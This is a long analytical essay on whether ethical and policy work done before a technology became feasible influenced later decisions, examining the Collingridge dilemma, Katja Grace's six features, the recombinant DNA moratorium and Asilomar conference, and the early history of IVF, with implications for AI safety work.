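# Did ethical and policy work done before a technology was feasible shape what happened later?

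## The claim that early work has low returns, and how to test it

From the late 1950s onwards, scientists, theologians and philosophers argued about test-tube babies, human cloning and the deliberate alteration of human genes, in some cases decades before any of these was possible. Several of these technologies were later developed, and governments, funding agencies and researchers had to decide what to permit. It is unclear how much the earlier arguments contributed to those decisions. A common sceptical view is that they contributed little, and that ethical and policy work done before a technology is feasible generally has low returns. This matters to people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because much of their effort has gone into systems that did not yet exist.

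Here, a technology counts as feasible from the date when a competent team could make it work, whether or not anyone had yet used it on people. Early work is ethical, policy or safety work done before that date, and its lead time is the number of years from the work to that date.

### The technologies and their dates

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that researchers have joined in the laboratory, often to grow it inside a bacterium. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising a human egg outside the body, and a doctor can then transfer the embryo to a womb. A somatic change alters the genes of body cells, such as blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit it, whereas a germline change alters the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos and is inherited by later generations.

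Cloning by nuclear transfer means moving the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. If the embryo grows to birth, the procedure is called reproductive cloning, and the offspring has the same nuclear genes as the donor. Genome editing changes a living cell's DNA at a chosen place, usually by cutting it there and letting the cell repair the cut. CRISPR, the tool that made editing cheap and easy, dates from 2012. Heritable genome editing means starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, egg or sperm.

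| Technology | Became feasible | First serious debate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1972–73 | 1971–73, on laboratory hazards | A year or so at most |
| IVF | 1969 (fertilisation); 1978 (first birth) | About 1971 | None before fertilisation; about seven years before the birth |
| Somatic gene change in patients | 1980s; first authorised treatment 1990 | 1963–67 | About twenty years |
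| Reproductive cloning | 1996 in a sheep; no confirmed human birth | 1957–63 | More than thirty years |
| Heritable genome editing | 2012–15; first births 2018 | 1963 on germline change in general; 2015 on CRISPR | About fifty years, or almost none |

Filling in the debate column takes some judgement. Historians have often dated the public argument over genetic engineering from the recombinant DNA experiments of 1972 and 1973, but *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces it back much further. In 1957 Hermann Muller, a Nobel-winning geneticist and lifelong eugenicist, told a symposium in the United States that some children would one day be the genetic twins of a single, specially selected person. The CIBA Foundation held a symposium in London on *Man and His Future* in 1962, and in April 1963 geneticists met in Ohio to discuss the experimental control of human heredity.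 The biologists who were then moving nuclei between frog cells did not intend to copy organisms, but journalists, novelists and ethicists took that idea from their results.

Lead time also depends on how broadly one describes the technology, as the last row of the table shows. Advocates of early work will prefer a broad description and sceptics a narrow one. A reasonable test is whether an early argument still applies to the later tool. For example, the objection that descendants cannot consent to being altered applies to CRISPR as well as to anything people imagined in 1963, whereas a worry about a particular method's error rate applies only to that method.

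### Why early work might achieve little

The low-returns claim is that effort on the ethics or safety of a distant technology usually achieves much less than the same effort would later. Four reasons support it.

Early work may have low returns because people misjudge the problem. In the late 1950s, Muller promoted cloning as a method of the future and doubted that anyone would succeed at "genetic surgery", his term for altering individual genes. Doctors now treat patients by altering their genes, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the value lost by seeing distant problems unclearly "nearsightedness". The technology may also never arrive, in which case the work will have been wasted and will have distracted the few ethicists available from technologies already in use. If it does arrive, people then will have better tools and information, and may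 do in a month what took their predecessors years. Finally, those with the power to act tend not to listen until a danger is close.

These discounts multiply. Suppose a technology has an even chance of arriving, the early workers have an even chance of picking the right problem, and their results have an even chance of reaching someone who can use them. If the chances are independent, seven efforts in eight come to nothing. The eighth is worth only what it adds over doing the same work later. The numbers are illustrative, and the chances are probably not independent, since a person who sees a problem clearly is also more likely to be listened to. Still, a sceptic can accept decent odds at every step and expect little from early work.

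The usual reply, and the main argument for early work, is that laws and professional norms are harder to establish later. They take years to form, and they form more easily before companies and patients depend on the practice they govern.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom coincide, because while a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

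Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects the prediction horn, and the difficulty of changing it once it is established the control horn.

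Collingridge was more pessimistic about prediction than many who doubt the value of early work. He thought attempts to forecast the effects of a young technology were bound to fail. He instead recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He also advised societies to keep several technical options open and avoid depending on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this advice.

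Croy makes a strong objection to the remedy of keeping decisions correctable. Doing so costs money, and early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much is worth spending. No one in 1908 could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring a pollution problem that no one had imagined. The advice gives no guidance unless people can predict something about a technology's effects. But Croy also points out that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was in some sense a new technology, yet people could forecast its effects far better than their great-grandparents could forecast those of the petrol car. That weakens the dilemma a good deal, because how much people could have foreseen then has to be judged case by case.

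The record since 1980 also counts against the bleakest reading, that control is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety risks and concludes that history clearly refutes this reading, though the tension is real and widespread. Regulators can often foresee the harm from a new technology because it comes through known pollutants or known flows of energy. Where the research itself is the source of danger, as with recombinant DNA, knowledge is very weak but control is strong, because public agencies pay for much of the work and the researchers know one another and can agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt to a kind of research or use. Control is much harder where the harm depends on how people respond to a new power, as when parents compete to enhance their children. It is harder still where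 one loose name, such as "cloning" or "artificial intelligence", covers many different activities. If this is right, early work had better prospects with recombinant DNA than with the genetic enhancement of children, whatever the lead time.

Writers on AI still cite the dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, applies it to the question of when to act. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out. One is to keep rules flexible enough to follow new knowledge, and the other is to work out as early as possible which futures a technology might bring and which rules people would then accept. A related school, anticipatory governance, does not try to predict a technology's path. *Who gets to be born* (2020) explains that its supporters want to build a society's general capacity to respond, through foresight exercises,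 public involvement and ethical reflection inside laboratories. On that view, early work could be useful even when its forecasts are wrong, because it leaves behind people and institutions that can deal with whatever arrives.

### Grace's six features

A more detailed form of the sceptical case came from a study of AI safety's own prospects. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, wanted to know whether efforts that resembled AI safety work had ever succeeded. Her employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She spoke with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about what made such efforts look unpromising to him, and settled on six features:

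- Novelty: the predicted event is unlike the problems people have met before.
- Little concern among scientists: highly credentialed and credible researchers are not very worried.
- A complex prediction: the forecast needs more involved reasoning than, for instance, the basic physics of climate change.
- A narrow solution: the work is useful only if the predicted problem turns up, unlike basic research or general capacity building.
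- Little feedback: people get one attempt, with few signs along the way of whether they are doing any good.
- Early action: work begins fifteen years or more before the predicted event.

People can get feedback on their efforts to prevent a disaster before it happens. Grace's example is the fear that climate change might halt the ocean current that warms Europe. Nobody can practise preventing that, but if the danger depends on the level of carbon dioxide in the air, people can track that level to learn whether their efforts are working. Early work on a technology often has no such measure.

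The list records what made one experienced evaluator doubtful and was not derived from a count of past successes and failures. Only the last of the six features is about timing. A danger one year away can be as novel and as hard to reason about as one twenty years away, so when an early effort fails, it may not be because it was early. Grace also measures her fifteen years to the date when people *expected* the event, which may be far from the date when the technology became feasible. By her measure, someone who in 1965 expected human clones by 1975 was not acting early, although the first cloned sheep was three decades away. Grace compared the six features with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which shared several of them but dealt almost entirely with immediate risks.

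### Four questions for every case

To compare the cases, one has to ask the same things of each:

1. What did people say beforehand, and who were they?
2. Did they foresee the right problem?
3. Does a documented line connect their work to a later decision?
4. What would have happened without it?

The speakers matter because a scientist in the field, a theologian and a member of parliament have very different chances of being heard. Dates matter too, because much of what people remember as foresight was a quick reaction to an already published result.

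Foresight is hard to judge because a warning can be sound even if the harm never comes. Grace observes that scientists who urge caution need not believe that disaster is more likely than not, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify precautions. The fair standard is what a careful person could have concluded from the evidence at the time. But this risks being too generous, because if a warning counts as good foresight whether or not anything happened, no outcome could count as evidence against it.

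A documented line is evidence in the sources that ties early work to a later decision, for example, that a committee reused a text, a person took part in both, or an institution carried the idea forward. Resemblance is not enough, and sometimes even personal contact is not. In 1970 the molecular biologist Maxine Singer invited the bioethicist Leon Kass and the biochemist Paul Berg to dinner. Kass afterwards sent an outline of the conversation with recommendations, including writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems. Three years later Singer co-signed a public letter about the hazards of recombinant DNA. Grace, who recounts this, says it is unclear whether Kass's advice influenced the letter.

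The counterfactual, what would have happened without the early work, is the hardest of the four to establish. A committee may borrow a rule from an old essay that it would quickly have worked out for itself. The best evidence comes from checking whether countries without the early debate reached the same rule, whether other people were proposing it at the time, and how fast officials acted once the technology arrived. The low-returns claim would be doubtful if, in a fair number of cases with long lead times, people foresaw the right problem, their work could be traced to later decisions, and it changed the outcome.

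### Influence, benefit and the choice of cases

Favourable answers to all four questions would show that early work had influence, but not that it did good. It might lead a government to ban a harmless treatment, or reassure the public about a dangerous one. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, the Asilomar conference plausibly averted regulation, and whether that was good for society depends on whether such research is better left unregulated. Historians can often settle whether an argument influenced a decision, but showing that the decision was right takes a separate argument, and people with different moral views may disagree about it. Someone who thinks human cloning is wrong in itself will count an early ban as a success even if cloning would have been safe, while someone who sees it as a fertility treatment will count the ban as a loss.

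A good outcome does not prove that the early work was good. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses research with a remote chance of catastrophe. When no catastrophe follows, the experts may have assessed the danger properly, or they may have known so little that the assessment was a ritual and everyone was lucky.

The choice of cases introduces another bias. Recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning and genome editing are famous because they were achieved, at least in animals, and caused controversy. People have also held early debates about technologies that never came to anything, and leaving out that effort makes early work look better than it is. Grace notes a similar problem in her own material, where the actions around Asilomar probably look effective because observers picked them out afterwards for their importance. Including molecular assemblers (machines that would build objects atom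 by atom) and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) partly corrects this bias, because people have worked on the dangers of both and nobody has yet built either. The choice of cases can also make early work look worse than it is. A problem that early work quietly prevented would leave no controversy for historians to study, and this bias is much harder to correct.

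### The founding of bioethics institutions

Many of the people in these debates belonged to a profession that barely existed before 1969. In the late 1960s, the philosopher Daniel Callahan was writing a book on abortion and kept coming across articles on new ethical problems in medicine. Callahan recalls in an anniversary essay for The Hastings Center that this led to the idea of a research organisation that would bring many disciplines together. He founded the center in 1969 with Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist and neighbour. It started on the second floor of Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bioethics Centers*, the founders deliberately stayed outside the universities because academic departments kept to their own subjects.

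The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in Washington in July 1971. Its founder, the obstetrician André Hellegers, thought that the ethics of reproductive medicine deserved sustained scholarship instead of occasional conferences. According to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, the institute went on to provide the field's basic resources: a specialist library in 1973, an annual training course in 1975, a bibliography and an encyclopedia. Its leading figures included LeRoy Walters, who directed its bioethics center, and Robert Veatch, who later headed the institute.

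The origins of these institutions complicate the idea that early work builds capacity. Callahan and Gaylin were responding to dialysis machines and ventilators, which hospitals were already using, and the Hastings Center's first major project was the definition of brain death. Genetics and reproduction were on the agenda from early on, but people created the institutions largely in response to the medicine of the time. The institutions then had staff available for questions about the future. *Bioethics Centers* concedes that it is hard to gauge how much such centers went on to influence policy.

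*The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* dates the start of the field in Britain to the 1980s, a decade or more after the first American centers. In 1982, four years after the first IVF birth, the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. The committee had seven members from medicine and science and eight from other walks of life.

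## Recombinant DNA, 1970 to 1982

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 is the best-known case of scientists restraining their own research because of a possible danger, and people still cite it as a model for handling new technologies. Molecular biologists had voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments the previous summer, and at Asilomar, in California, they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. By then researchers had been joining DNA from different organisms for more than two years, so most of the safety work came after the technique was feasible.

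### Berg's tumour-virus experiment

In the spring of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial DNA. He wanted to learn whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether SV40 genes would also multiply inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

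Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape and colonise people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest dated account of what followed. Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981 and established its rules on recombinant DNA.

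The call annoyed Berg, but he consulted colleagues and most of them disliked the plan too. The virologist David Baltimore thought that the chance of harm was small but that nobody could argue it was zero. In the autumn of 1971 Berg postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Mertz had already decided to drop the project because she did not want to be responsible for even a tiny chance of killing a million people.

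These fears had some basis. SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many of those vaccinated. Many molecular biologists also handled microbes carelessly. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most of the early researchers had very little training in microbiology (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

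Berg then organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held at Asilomar in January 1973, two years before the famous conference there. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case in which a known virus caused human cancer. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

Pollack's telephone call is the clearest piece of early work on these hazards, with a lead time of about a year. It succeeded quickly, probably because he objected to one planned experiment and spoke to the man who was about to do it. Pollack later said that if his career had depended on the technique, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

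### The Gordon Conference and the moratorium

In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Joining DNA had taken exceptional skill, but now many laboratories could do it. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the result into *E. coli*.

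Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. Singer and Söll warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if these seemed necessary.

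The Academy asked Berg to take charge. He gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, and in July eleven scientists signed the resulting letter. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter asked only for careful thought before anyone joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Baltimore later explained that the argument against these last experiments was vaguer, and that the group would have had more trouble getting a strong demand accepted. The signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

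The moratorium had no legal force, yet everyone seems to have observed it, including scientists who thought the fears exaggerated. In 1974, British authorities also set up a working party, and a French funding agency imposed a similar halt through its grant reviews. Both were reacting to the American letter, so we can't tell from either country what would have happened without it.

### The Asilomar conference

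The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. The organisers had invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its hazards.

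Three working groups brought proposals. The group on plasmids wanted a long, strict set of rules, which angered part of the audience. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the July letter but now called for the moratorium to end without such rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little.

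Two events helped the participants agree. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner argued for weakening the bacteria themselves, so that they would die if they escaped, and some of the scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how the courts might treat a scientist whose experiment injured someone. Berg told Grace that the lawyers' session had changed the outcome quite dramatically, because people who had simply wanted to carry on now felt that they had to recommend something.

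The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They expected to lose a vote on it and planned not to hold one, but the participants insisted. Brenner proposed testing opinion on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Almost everyone agreed. At noon only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the whole statement. The next day a new NIH body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The same committee later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy.

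### How the rules matched containment to risk

The final version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, rests on the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk. Physical containment means equipment and working habits that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment means using bacteria, and plasmids or viruses to carry the genes, that cannot survive or spread outside it. The statement has four levels:

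| Estimated risk | Main laboratory precautions | Bacteria and gene carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Ordinary |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; limited access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Ordinary, until safer ones exist |
| Moderate | Gloves; lower air pressure inside, so that air flows inwards; filters on vacuum lines | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
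| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested and able to grow only in the laboratory |

A researcher who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria, because the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Once she had characterised a piece of the DNA, she could relax the precautions for it. If she used frog DNA instead, she could start in a low-risk laboratory with the safest bacteria available.

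An organism has to get past both kinds of containment to do harm. If, for illustration, one bacterium in a thousand escapes from the room and one escaped bacterium in a million survives, then one in a billion gets past both, assuming the two chances are independent. A laboratory with a well-tested weakened strain could therefore use simpler equipment.

The statement also listed experiments that nobody should yet do, even in the best laboratories: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The scientists expected to revise all of this, and wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

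The advisory committee took more than a year to turn the statement into permanent guidelines. In July 1975 it weakened a draft by its own subcommittee, and 48 biologists petitioned the NIH in protest. The NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and host bacteria from EK1 to EK3. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, which according to Baltimore paid for more than 90 per cent of the research. Companies were not bound by the guidelines but followed them anyway. Berg thought they did so more strictly than most universities, because a firm that ignored them risked angry neighbours and closure.

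Some scientists still wanted tighter control. Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology called the guidelines inadequate. Singer, in *Letter from Maxine Singer to Robert L. Sinsheimer*, objected that his own laboratory was doing what she considered recombinant DNA experiments. Neither had much evidence about the risk.

### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation of the rules

Debate continued outside science despite the guidelines. In the summer of 1976, while Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 experiments in the city, then appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Early in 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the city wrote these into law. Other cities and towns held their own debates. *Dealing With Experts*, by the left-wing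 scientists' group Science for the People, reports that molecular biology was receiving local front-page coverage for the first time. According to the National Library of Medicine, Singer argued that only national standards could protect the public without burdening researchers with widely varying local rules.

The House Committee on Science and Technology (1977) held hearings on recombinant DNA research between March and September 1977, with Singer among the witnesses. Berg remembered a senator calling the research the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. Members of both chambers proposed bills to regulate it, but none became law.

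Berg attributed this mostly to money. In his account, the concerns vanished after the founding of Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, and its first sale of shares. Genentech was founded in 1976, which fits his account, but it first sold shares in October 1980, about two years after the main bills had lapsed. Commercial promise may have weakened support for regulation, but new evidence of safety probably did too. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts on infection concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ.

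The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. In *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979), Singer said that the revised guidelines, published in January 1979, included procedures for changing them continually. By 1982 the NIH no longer required special containment for most experiments.

### How much the scientists foresaw

Grace found little long-range foresight at Asilomar. Baltimore told her that participants had spent little time on dangers more than about five years away. He did not know of anyone who had predicted such an efficient way of joining DNA, and thought he probably would have known if someone had. Grace searched too and found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technique many years ahead.

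People had foreseen the general problem, though. Biochemists made working viral DNA and RNA in the test tube in the late 1960s, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that this raised the question of what would happen if such a creation made people ill. Peterson says many scientists in the 1960s thought manipulating genes was likely to pose significant hazards. But there is no sign that anyone turned these worries into safety rules or experiments before 1971.

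Some useful work was possible much earlier. A major unknown at Asilomar was whether K-12 could survive in the human gut and pass its plasmids to other bacteria. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had studied this by giving the strain to people, and the results they presented at the conference suggested that the risk was low. Neither experiment required recombinant DNA. Laboratories had kept K-12 since the 1920s, so someone who took the worries of the 1960s seriously could have answered much of the question several years before the moratorium. This is the best example I know of in this history of early work that would have been useful whatever technique arrived.

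The feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether those at Asilomar should have known this. Anderson thought too few participants understood infectious disease, and compared the rest to innocents abroad. The plasmid group's report included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them. Two more years passed before experts stopped fearing that K-12 would become dangerous. But nobody in 1975 knew how bacteria would behave with animal or viral genes inside them, so a short pause was reasonable. It is harder to defend keeping the strict rules until the end of 1978, more than a year after the Falmouth meeting.

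### What the conference changed

The best-supported benefit is safer laboratories. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that the spread of physical precautions was among Asilomar's most important results. Newcomers from other fields had to learn how to handle microbes, which was worth doing whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. The biological precautions worked less well than people believed because the weakened bacteria were hardier than they seemed. If the danger had been real, the rules would have reduced it by an unknown amount.

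Berg also believed that scientists earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. But he was judging events he had taken part in, and the next few years count against his view. Fredrickson describes about five years of recrimination, with lawsuits, town meetings and draft laws, and he thought the scientists had put their freedom at risk by restricting themselves.

The effect on legislation is similarly uncertain. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had benefited from their openness and that the country had avoided restrictive national laws. The guidelines gave Congress less reason to act, and the NIH could loosen them without a new statute. But the moratorium had also shown the public that leading biologists considered some of their own experiments too dangerous to do. Without it, there might have been fewer demands for a law, or more if the public had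 learned of the risks from a newspaper exposé.

There were drawbacks too. Researchers lost time and had to pay for special laboratories. Baltimore thought fear of engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural germs, which he still considered more promising as weapons.

### Influence from the debate on human genetic engineering

By 1973 there was a sizeable literature on the ethics of genetic engineering, mainly about changing human beings. In *The New Biology* (1971), for example, Kass warned that the power for "human engineering" was coming and would probably have profound social consequences. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is Grace's main source, believed that most scientists in the field had come across some of this literature.

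Kass had raised such concerns with Berg at the 1970 dinner with Singer and in the letter that followed. Berg recalled that he was unpersuaded and thought many of the fears were red herrings. He did change his plans less than a year later, after Pollack and others criticised a particular experiment. Krimsky suggests that Singer may have taken Kass's advice more seriously. But two other scientists asked her in 1973 to put the hazards on the programme, and the participants voted to write to the Academy. Their letter might well have appeared even if she had never met Kass.

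The link through Richard Roblin is better documented. Roblin, a Harvard microbiologist, had co-written a 1972 article in *Science* on the responsible use of gene therapy. In March 1974, while preparing a lecture on bioethics, he remembered the Gordon Conference letter and wrote to the Academy to ask what had happened to it. The Academy referred him to Berg, who invited him to the April meeting. Roblin became its scribe, reworked the drafts of the moratorium letter, and later joined the Asilomar organising committee. One of the letter's main drafters therefore became involved through his interest in bioethics, but no source traces any of the letter's recommendations to his earlier writing.

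The Hastings Center also supplied people. Maxine Singer's husband Daniel, a lawyer and one of the Center's officers, assembled the legal panel at Asilomar, and Harold Green, a lawyer and trustee of the Center, spoke on the first day. But Dworkin, who had written to Berg on his own initiative to ask for a place, gave the talk that most affected the scientists. He frightened them with the prospect of lawsuits. Sinsheimer was dismayed that his colleagues responded to the legal threat and not to the moral questions.

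The earlier debate also affected Mertz, who had come to Stanford from MIT with doubts about helping to develop genetic engineering at all. Krimsky argues that the speed of the reaction at the Gordon Conference shows that the earlier debate had prepared scientists. That is plausible, but bioethics was only one influence. The scientists also had in mind the atomic bomb, the Vietnam War and the environmental movement, and tumour-virus researchers had their own safety worries. Molecular biologists in Basel had discussed the hazards of hybrid DNA in September 1972, nine months before the Gordon Conference. Someone would probably have raised the alarm without the bioethicists, though perhaps with less support.

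### The narrow agenda and its critics

The organisers deliberately left human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. The conference therefore did not address human genetic engineering, which ethicists had discussed for a decade, although *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) lists the altering of human evolution among the fears of the time. One working group did add a warning about military uses and recommended an international treaty against them.

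Krimsky criticised the conference for setting aside deliberate misuse and commercial uses, and for drawing most of its participants from fields that would benefit from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. He thought the organisers mainly wanted to avoid losing control of the issues. Science for the People had argued similarly in an open letter to the conference, saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

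In 2025 the historian Benjamin Hurlbut took up this criticism in an essay in *Science*, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. He argued that Asilomar's main legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule. In his view, this approach may win scientists autonomy and public acquiescence for a while, but it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

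Berg and Baltimore replied to such criticism that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants could discuss whether a bacterium might survive outside the laboratory and reach a conclusion. Berg contrasted this with later conferences on embryonic stem cells, where people disagreed about when life begins and did not address one another's arguments. This is a good argument for keeping the technical meeting narrow, but it does not show that the public had to stay out. The Cambridge review board, which had a lay majority, studied the question for several months and accepted most of the scientists' rules. The board had the advantage of starting from guidelines that experts had already written.

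A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried the opposite approach. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that some 300 people from six continents attended, including activists, artists, social scientists and Indigenous representatives, and that the agenda ran from biological weapons to the ownership of biotechnology. They could not agree on a position for each theme and instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of attendees. Cobb observes that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve. The later meeting had no comparable decision to make, so its failure to agree is only weak evidence for the organisers' view.

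Cobb also describes two issues that the narrow agenda left out. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A few weeks before the conference, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California were seeking to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the patent effort had become public at the time, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. Yi (2025) also treats the disputes over safety and commercialisation as related.

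Others at the anniversary doubted that anyone could repeat the original meeting. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the work could be kept under control in 1975 because so few people did it. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide. Scientists nevertheless used Asilomar as a model for the 2015 meetings on genome editing, and some at the anniversary wanted to apply it to technologies that barely exist, such as mirror life. Cobb also argues for debating whether to develop a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, because little can be done to restrict it once large financial interests are involved.

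## In vitro fertilisation, 1969 to 1996

Scientists and ethicists had been arguing for several years about conceiving children in the laboratory by the time of the Asilomar conference. In February 1969 the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards announced that he had fertilised human eggs outside the body. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. That left nine years for critics to object and officials to act before anyone could point to a healthy baby. The objections did not stop IVF, but they may have influenced who paid for and regulated it, especially in the United States.

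### Edwards's experiments

Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, traces Edwards's work from documents as well as from participants' memories, several of which turn out to be wrong. Martin Johnson was one of Edwards's first doctoral students and plainly admires him. Edwards had trained in genetics, and until 1968 he mainly wanted to understand and prevent inherited disease. In 1965 he published a research programme in *The Lancet*, proposing to fertilise human eggs, check the embryos for abnormal chromosomes, transfer only female embryos in families with sex-linked diseases, and help women with blocked fallopian tubes. He also suggested transferring one embryo at a time to avoid multiple pregnancies.

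Some opposition came before the technique worked. In the early 1960s the director of the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where Edwards then worked, banned any research on human IVF there. In Bologna, the Catholic Church made Daniele Petrucci stop his experiments on artificial fertilisation.

Edwards's main technical difficulty was that fresh sperm cannot fertilise an egg until they have undergone changes that normally happen in the woman's body. His colleague Barry Bavister found that hamster sperm would undergo these changes in a more alkaline fluid, and Edwards tried the fluid with human sperm. Of 56 eggs, 18 showed signs of fertilisation, and only two had the two nuclei, one from each parent, that normal fertilisation produces. The result was modest, but the experiment was well controlled and convinced other scientists where earlier claims had not.

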